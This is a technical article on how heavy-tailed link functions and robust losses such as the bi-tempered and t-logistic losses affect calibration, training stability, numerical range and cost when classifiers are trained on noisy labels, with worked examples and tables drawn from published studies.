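If every label flips with the same known probability r, the true probability is

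(noisy probability − r) / (1 − 2r).

In the example, (0.794 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 0.99. The formula multiplies errors in the model's predictions by 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and by 5 at 40%. It fails at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The correction is also sensitive to the assumed flip rate. Someone who assumed 15% flips would get 0.92 instead of 0.99, and someone who assumed 25% would get 1.09, which isn't a probability. With more than two classes, the equivalent step is to invert the transition matrix, which isn't always possible.

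A single noise rate is not enough to correct the probabilities when the noise depends on the input. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but only 2% of those on obvious messages. A message with a true spam probability of 0.99 then has a spam label with probability 0.970, and correcting this for 20% flips gives 1.28, which is not a valid probability. Boundary-consistent noise has this pattern, so the simple formula is least suitable for the kind of mistake human annotators often make.

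The correction can also be made during fitting. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) replaces each recorded label with a corrected value whose average equals the true label. For a single label with 20% symmetric flips, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. Because log loss is linear in the label, the average loss on these values matches the loss on clean labels. But with a label of 1.33, the loss falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1, so the loss has no minimum for a model that can fit each example separately. The method avoids this by fitting only one- or two-parameter adjustments to an existing model's output.

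If a model has an explicit flip rate, like the one in the University of Edinburgh notes, the user can correct its probabilities after training by dropping the flip term and reporting the underlying logistic probability.

### How a heavy tail makes predictions cautious

In practice, models rarely reach the minimiser at every input. A heavy tail then tends to cause underconfidence, because high probabilities require large gaps between activations and most training procedures limit the size of activations. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the favoured class a probability of 0.993 under the logistic link, 0.94 under the Cauchy link and 0.84 under a tempered softmax with t2 = 2.

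A penalty on large weights lowers the heavy-tailed model's confidence more than the logistic model's, even though both losses are strictly proper. Suppose, for example, that the true probability is 0.99, the labels are clean, and training minimises the expected log loss plus 0.005 times the squared gap. The logistic model then settles at a probability of 0.96 and the tempered model with t2 = 2 at 0.81. Part of the difference is due to scale, because the tempered link is only half as steep at a gap of zero. Rescaling it to the same steepness raises its probability to 0.87, which is still much too low.

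Early stopping has a similar effect, which grows with the number of classes because confident predictions then need even larger logit gaps. Any underconfidence from the heavy tail should be much milder with the t2 = 1.05 that Amid and colleagues used on ImageNet than with the t2 = 4 they used on MNIST.

Neural networks usually have the opposite problem. Komisarenko and Kull explain in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that proper losses encourage calibration on the training data, but the gap between training and test performance leaves the network overconfident on new data. They add that the focal loss, though improper, often gives better-calibrated test predictions than cross-entropy. A heavy tail could likewise improve calibration by making the network's predictions less confident, depending on how overconfident they would otherwise have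 been.

Robust losses can also make probability estimates less precise. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) studies a family of proper losses that runs from log loss to squared error, with an ordinary softmax throughout. Squared error is, up to a factor, the bi-tempered loss at t1 = 0 and t2 = 1. Moving towards squared error makes the fit more robust when the model has the wrong form, but when the form is right, the same amount of data gives noisier estimates.

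### What measurements exist

Few studies directly measure the calibration of heavy-tailed models. The papers that introduced the two-temperature and bi-tempered losses report only accuracy. For robit models, the closest evidence comes from Koenker and Yoon's simulations and the London travel data. In the simulations, a model with a fitted tail gave more accurate probabilities than probit. In the travel data, robit very slightly improved the log-likelihood on new trips. Neither involved known label errors.

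Researchers have measured calibration for bounded losses used with an ordinary softmax. They usually report expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) notes that this measure is not a proper scoring rule and can conflict with log loss, which also reflects how well predictions separate the classes. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* reports a collapsed training run in which the network predicted almost the same probability for all 2,731 signs, yet had a calibration error of only 0.0001.

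Bondugula and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets with symmetric noise in the training and validation labels. The table shows their test results, in per cent, for cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy.

| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy, 40% noise | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, 20% noise | Calibration error, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Cross-entropy | 87.4 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 33.5 |
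| FashionMNIST | Generalised | 89.7 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 32.6 |
| SVHN | Generalised | 92.8 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generalised | 83.8 | 6.1 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 42.3 | 22.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Generalised | 51.4 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 37.2 |

They describe their measure as covering the probabilities of all classes. But an average over ten classes could not exceed 20%, so the figures seem to be on the scale of confidence in the predicted class.

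On that reading, the noisy posterior explains the FashionMNIST results well. At 40% noise, a network with 87.4% accuracy that learned the probabilities of the noisy labels exactly would have an average confidence of about 53%, which is 34 points below its accuracy. The measured calibration error is 33.5 points. At 20% noise, the same calculation gives 17.7 points, and the measured error is 17.3. Overconfidence can't account for errors this large, because it can contribute no more than the network's error rate, which is 12.6% at 40% noise.

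Generalised cross-entropy reduces the calibration error at 40% noise on all three ten-class datasets, as expected if its sharpening offsets the effect of the flipped labels. On CIFAR-100, it increases the error. Networks trained on the clean CIFAR-100 labels already have a calibration error of 22%, probably because they are overconfident. With cross-entropy, noise lowers their confidence and happens to bring them close to calibration, while the sharpening in generalised cross-entropy cancels this reduction in confidence.

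The sign language results resemble those on CIFAR-100. Averaged over three runs, cross-entropy's calibration error rose from 0.25 with clean labels to 0.28 with 20% noise, while generalised cross-entropy's rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Generalised cross-entropy was still ten points more accurate at 20% noise. Individual runs varied a lot. In the separate run used to choose settings, cross-entropy had a calibration error of 0.127 at 20% noise, less than half its three-run average.

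The minimiser can also be a poor guide to what a trained network does. In theory, the loss 1 − p_c leads to all-or-nothing predictions. Bondugula and colleagues trained a network with a convex version of this loss on clean FashionMNIST, and it reached 91.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 73.5%. Nearly all of that calibration error must be underconfidence, because the network misclassified only 8.2% of the images.

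### Refitting the probabilities

A user with clean held-out labels can correct the probabilities after training without knowing why they are wrong. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which fits a single ordinary temperature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that this method typically reduces expected calibration error from around 8–10% to below 2%.

Temperature scaling works when predictions are too cautious or too confident by a consistent factor, so it should repair much of the underconfidence from penalties on large weights. However, it can't change the shape of the tail. Suppose the true probabilities follow a logistic curve, but the model passes the correct gaps between class scores through a tempered softmax with t2 = 2. A gap of 2 then gives a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.81 instead of 0.98. Correcting the first would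 require multiplying the gap by 3.6 and correcting the second would require multiplying it by 13.6, so no single temperature fits both.

Platt scaling would fix the probabilities in this example because it fits a new logistic curve, with its own slope and intercept, to the raw gap. So a user could train with a heavy-tailed link to protect the decision boundary, then replace the link to get better probabilities. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, is more flexible but needs more held-out data.

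Calibration methods fitted to held-out labels will push a correct prediction of 0.99 towards 0.794 if those labels contain the same 20% of random flips as the training labels. *LWCal* (2026) finds that Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a related method can all be unreliable when the calibration labels are corrupted. It proposes giving less weight to held-out labels that disagree with the model's predictions, and a second version uses a more conservative fit when many labels disagree. This weighting can hide a model's overconfidence, because it also gives less weight to correct labels that the model confidently got wrong.

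*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead estimates the true accuracy in each confidence bin from the accuracy on noisy labels. This requires only the average noise rate in each bin, not a judgement about every label. For example, with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a bin in which 54.4% of predictions match the recorded labels has a true accuracy of about 90%. If annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous images, the low-confidence bins will have higher noise rates. Relabelling a small set of examples from each bin could provide estimates of these rates.

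## What does a heavy tail do to training stability and cost?

A heavy tail slows the first steps of training and requires larger activations. If the loss also gives less weight to improbable labels, training can reach different solutions depending on its starting point. The heavy-tailed link takes more computation than softmax and has a temperature that must be chosen.

### The slow start

At the start of training, each of the K classes has a probability near 1/K, so the bi-tempered gradient is roughly the softmax gradient multiplied by K^(−(t2−t1)).

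The link adds a second delay because, when the label's probability is near 1/K, a small change in its activation changes that probability only K^(−(t2−1)) times as much as under softmax. With both delays, one small step of plain gradient descent on the activations raises the label's probability K^(−(2·t2−t1−1)) times as much as it would with softmax and cross-entropy. The table applies both formulas to the published settings, with values relative to 1 for softmax and cross-entropy.

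| Dataset | t1, t2 | Optimiser | Gradient at the start | First rise in the label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 0.5, 4 | AdaDelta | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.8, 1.2 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.16 | 0.063 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.9, 1.05 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.35 | 0.25 |

With the MNIST temperatures, the initial gradient on CIFAR-100 would be a ten-millionth of its size under softmax, which may be partly why Amid and colleagues ended up with milder temperatures on the datasets with more classes. The optimiser could be another reason. The only network with a very heavy tail was also the only one trained with AdaDelta, which, unlike gradient descent with momentum, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients.

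A higher learning rate only partly compensates for the small initial gradient. On CIFAR-100, multiplying the learning rate by 6.3 makes the initial updates as large as under softmax. But once an example's label reaches a probability of 0.1, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes, its update would be more than twice as large as under softmax.

### Larger activations

The next table gives the input that the tempered exponential needs to produce a given probability. This input is the class's activation minus the normaliser.

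| Probability | t2 = 1 (softmax) | t2 = 1.05 | t2 = 1.2 | t2 = 2 | t2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.9 | −9 | −333 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −7.6 | −99 | −330,000 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −8.3 | −14.9 | −999 | −330,000,000 |

Weight decay discourages such large values because it penalises the squared size of the weights. To give one of 100 classes a probability of 0.9, a network with t2 = 1.2 needs a gap of 14.8 between activations, compared with 6.8 under softmax. If the last layer alone supplies the difference, its penalty becomes 4.7 times as large. With ten classes and t2 = 4, its weights would have to be about 55,000 times as large as under softmax, and the penalty about three billion times as large. A deep network can spread this growth over its layers, so with four layers the weights in each would need to be only about 15 times as large. A weight decay tuned for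 softmax could still keep the network's probabilities close to uniform.

Multiplying all activations by a fixed number c before applying the link function reduces both problems. The gradients become c times as large, and each resulting change in activation has c times the effect, so early learning is c² times as fast. In the MNIST setting, c would need to be about 1,800 to cancel the slow start.

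Very large activations also cause numerical problems. The largest half-precision number is 65,504, far below 330,000. Standard 32-bit numbers have enough range, but they are spaced 1/64 apart near 243,000, the gap that ten classes need for a probability of 0.9 at t2 = 4. If the top activation is that large and the others are zero, subtracting the normaliser leaves −0.124, and rounding can shift the top probability by about half a percentage point. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the spacing is 1,024 and the result is meaningless. Subtracting the largest activation from all the others first, in 32-bit arithmetic, avoids the problem because the normaliser then stays small. At t2 = 1.2 or below, ordinary activations don't cause this problem.

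### More than one minimum

With two classes, the Tsallis loss with t1 below t2 is convex at large margins and concave at small ones. The proof in *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* locates the change. If r is the rival's probability divided by the label's, it happens where

t2 (1 + 1/r) = (t2 − t1)(1 + r^t2).

In t-logistic regression with t2 = 1.6, an example's pull on the model is strongest when the model gives its label a probability of 0.33. Also setting t1 = 0.6 moves this peak to 0.41. Below the peak, the pull weakens as the fit gets worse, so training may leave the example poorly fitted.

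The starting point can determine which minimum training reaches, even in a mail filter with one weight, w, and no intercept. Suppose 50 correctly labelled spam messages have a feature value of 1, and one spam message with a value of 100 is mislabelled "legitimate". Logistic loss has a single minimum at w = −0.011, where the filter classifies every message as legitimate. t-logistic loss with t2 = 2 has two minima. One, at w = −0.016, also classifies every message as legitimate and has a total loss of 35.3. The other, at w = 49, classifies all 51 messages correctly and has a loss of 9.5. The loss peaks between them at w = 0.068, so gradient descent from zero reaches the worse minimum. Starting from the logistic solution leads to the same minimum, because that solution is also below the peak.

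This example is deliberately extreme, but the reason for the failure is general. When all weights are zero, every label has the same probability, so a robust loss discounts none of them. The first step of a linear model then points in the same direction as under logistic loss.

Ding and Vishwanathan describe t-logistic regression as "fairly robust to the choice of initial values", based on tests with synthetic and real data. They fit it by block coordinate descent, which updates one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. Feng, Xu and colleagues objected in *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (2014) that the method guarantees only a local optimum of the loss, not the true parameters. This objection is about what has been proved, so it doesn't contradict the experimental results.

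The two-temperature method reportedly has low sensitivity to starting values, but the evidence is limited because the starting weights varied so little. They came from a normal distribution with variance 10^(−10), so they were typically about 0.00001 from zero. Training from such similar starts should produce nearly identical solutions, even when a better minimum exists elsewhere.

Training can reach the same solution every time and still produce a poor classifier. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* repeatedly fitted t-logistic regression to Long and Servedio's four-example problem, with 30% of labels flipped and γ = 1/60. Every trial ended at the same weights, which misclassify half the examples. A better optimiser would not have helped, because any weights that classify all four examples correctly have a higher expected loss.

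Feng and colleagues' method discards examples with very large feature values, then chooses the weights that maximise the sum of label times score, leaving out the largest terms. A linear program can do this without getting stuck in local minima. In the simplest case, with plenty of data, the distance between the estimated and true directions is at most 3.54 times the ratio of corrupted to clean examples. If a tenth of the data is corrupt, this bound is 0.39. At about 36% corruption it reaches 2, the largest possible distance, and becomes uninformative.

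The guarantee requires features without heavy tails and a limit on the number of outliers. The two-temperature paper calls such requirements impractical. Apart from trimming, the method maximises the same quantity as the unhinged loss, which can lead to a poor direction when the features are unevenly distributed.

Other non-convex losses can still be easy to minimize when the features are well behaved. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) studies logistic regression with explicit flip rates. It proves that, under its assumptions, the likelihood has with high probability only one stationary point within a bounded region, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) simulates linear regression with Tukey's loss, which becomes flat for large errors. With normally distributed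 features, training from random starts converged to a single minimum, even when many of the responses were contaminated. Neither result covers a heavy-tailed link, and normally distributed features would almost never include a value like the 100 in the mail example.

### Hard and rare examples

A loss that discounts improbable labels discounts both wrong labels and correct ones that the network hasn't learned. The table shows how strongly an example pulls on the activation of its labelled class in the CIFAR-100 setting, assuming the other 99 classes share the remaining probability equally.

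| Probability of the label | Logistic loss | Bi-tempered loss (0.8, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.025 |

Under the bi-tempered loss, an example whose label the model gives a probability of 0.001 has only a fifth as much influence on training as one whose label it gives 0.1. This is intended for mislabeled examples, but it also means the network may learn an unusual photograph with a correct label late or never.

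Rare classes are at a further disadvantage because networks tend to learn how common each class is before they learn to recognise it. The network soon gives a class that makes up 0.1% of the data a probability of about 0.001. With a temperature gap of 0.4, each of its examples then has less than a sixth of the weight of an example from a class that makes up 10%. The rare class also has a hundred times fewer examples, so its total weight is about 630 times smaller than the common class's. With the MNIST gap of 3.5, the weight per example would be ten million times smaller instead of about six times. Overall accuracy barely falls when the network fails to learn a rare class, so accuracy for each class is worth checking when the gap is large.

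The gap between t1 and t2 causes this neglect, not the tail alone. A matching loss, with t1 = t2, does not discount any examples. For a given t1 below 1, a heavy tail even makes recovery easier, because a hard example keeps some influence if the network later improves. With a light tail, a capped loss can neglect that example almost permanently.

### Steadier results on noisy labels

Despite these risks, Amid and colleagues found that training on MNIST with noisy labels was more stable with the bi-tempered loss than with logistic loss. The network trained with logistic loss fit the wrong labels sooner, and its accuracy varied considerably more.

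Slower learning could explain some of this, because a network that learns more slowly also takes longer to memorise wrong labels. AdaDelta should remove much of that effect, but a comparison with logistic loss at several lower learning rates would show how much remains.

The linear experiments support the same conclusion. When 10% of labels were flipped, on examples far from the boundary, the reported uncertainty in accuracy was smaller for the two-temperature method than for logistic regression on all six datasets. It was ±0.46 points against ±2.67 on Splice, and ±0.03 against ±0.74 on SVMguide. With random flips, the differences were smaller, and the two-temperature method's uncertainty was slightly larger on MNIST.

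The order reverses on ImageNet with its original labels, where the uncertainty was ±0.16 for both bi-tempered networks, compared with ±0.07 and ±0.11 for logistic loss. So the steadiness of the bi-tempered loss seems to come from resisting heavy label noise and may not carry over to cleaner data.

### The price of the normaliser

Softmax requires one exponential per class and one sum, while the tempered softmax repeats a similar calculation until its normaliser converges. The 2017 version of the two-temperature paper reports running times on clean data, apparently in seconds.

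| Dataset | Logistic | t-logistic | Two-temperature | Two-temperature ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.18 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 22 |
| SVMguide | 0.06 | 2.29 | 8.58 | 143 |
| Mushrooms | 0.75 | 9.47 | 25.46 | 34 |
| MNIST | 8.14 | 44.92 | 575.45 | 71 |
| USPS | 1.48 | 79.63 | 39.77 | 27 |
| Letters | 0.97 | 8.17 | 52.32 | 54 |

The paper attributes the longer times to the non-convex loss as well as the normaliser. Differences in software also contribute. These figures therefore overstate the time the link itself must add. The 2017 version suggests a general-purpose root finder for the normaliser, whereas the version published in 2019 offers iterative algorithms that need only a few steps.

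The supplement to the 2019 version proves that the fixed-point updates approach the answer steadily from one side. Stopping too soon therefore always makes the normaliser too small, so the probabilities add up to more than one. The released code's default of five updates can be too few even for ten classes at t2 = 4, the MNIST setting. If one activation is 500 above the rest, five updates give the top class a probability of 0.266 instead of 0.228, and the probabilities add up to 1.04. Ten updates give the top class 0.235. The ranking of the classes is correct throughout.

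In a large network, the extra arithmetic is minor. Five updates for 1,000 classes take a few thousand power calculations per image, while a 50-layer residual network performs around four billion multiplications. The extra computation could matter more in a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words, mainly because each update rereads all the activations. Da Costa and Modenesi describe fast GPU code that removes much of the speed penalty of entmax. Part of the speedup comes from skipping classes with zero probability, but a heavy-tailed link gives every class a nonzero probability.

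### Choosing the temperatures

Google's released code for the bi-tempered logistic loss turns label smoothing off by default. It has no default for t1 or t2, so users have to choose both.

A grid search is simple but requires many training runs. Trying five values for each of the two temperatures and three learning rates takes 75 runs, compared with three for logistic loss. Amid and colleagues used this method with noisy validation data. Systematic errors in those labels would distort the search, as they would early stopping, because temperatures that help the network learn the errors would score better.

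Temperatures should be compared by accuracy, or by one fixed loss for all settings, because their training losses are on different scales. A label with probability 0.5 has a Tsallis loss of 0.69 at t1 = 1, 0.59 at t1 = 0.5 and 0.50 at t1 = 0. Lowering t1 reduces the loss of every label even if the predictions stay the same.

For the same reason, a network can't learn t1 by minimising its training loss. Gradient descent would keep lowering t1 whether or not any labels were wrong. But the tail temperature, t2, is part of the model of the labels, so training can estimate it by maximum likelihood if t1 is fixed at 1, as Liu did with the degrees of freedom in robit regression. The estimate may still be unreliable, since larger weights can partly offset a heavier tail. Da Costa and Modenesi warn of a similar problem when a model learns an entropic index and an ordinary temperature together, and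 advise fixing one or tying the two to each other.

They suggest learning the loss temperature from held-out data, a prior distribution, or both. In a small experiment on a three-class problem with an ordinary softmax, they chose t1 using clean validation data and a weak prior centred on 1. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Labels corrupted | Learned t1 | Accuracy, t1 = 1 | Accuracy, learned t1 |
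|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 85.1% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 68.5% | 76.6% |
| 40% | 0.08 | 53.2% | 64.8% |

The learned value of t1 fell as the noise rose, but it was already far below 1 with clean labels. Da Costa and Modenesi explain that the classes overlap and that accuracy then hardly depends on t1, so the learned value is a poor measure of label noise. The method also needs clean labels, which could instead have been used to decide when to stop training the baseline.

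Annealing, which changes the temperatures during training, could avoid the slow start. Amid and colleagues list it as future work. The two temperatures would need different treatment because changing t2 immediately alters the network's predicted probabilities, while changing t1 does not. If one of ten activations is 10 above the others, raising t2 from 1 to 4 cuts the top probability from 0.9996 to 0.101. A schedule could therefore fix t2 at, for example, 1.2 and start with t1 = 1.2, where the loss discounts no examples. It could then lower t1 to 0.8 once the network has learned the common patterns, ideally before it starts to memorise wrong labels.
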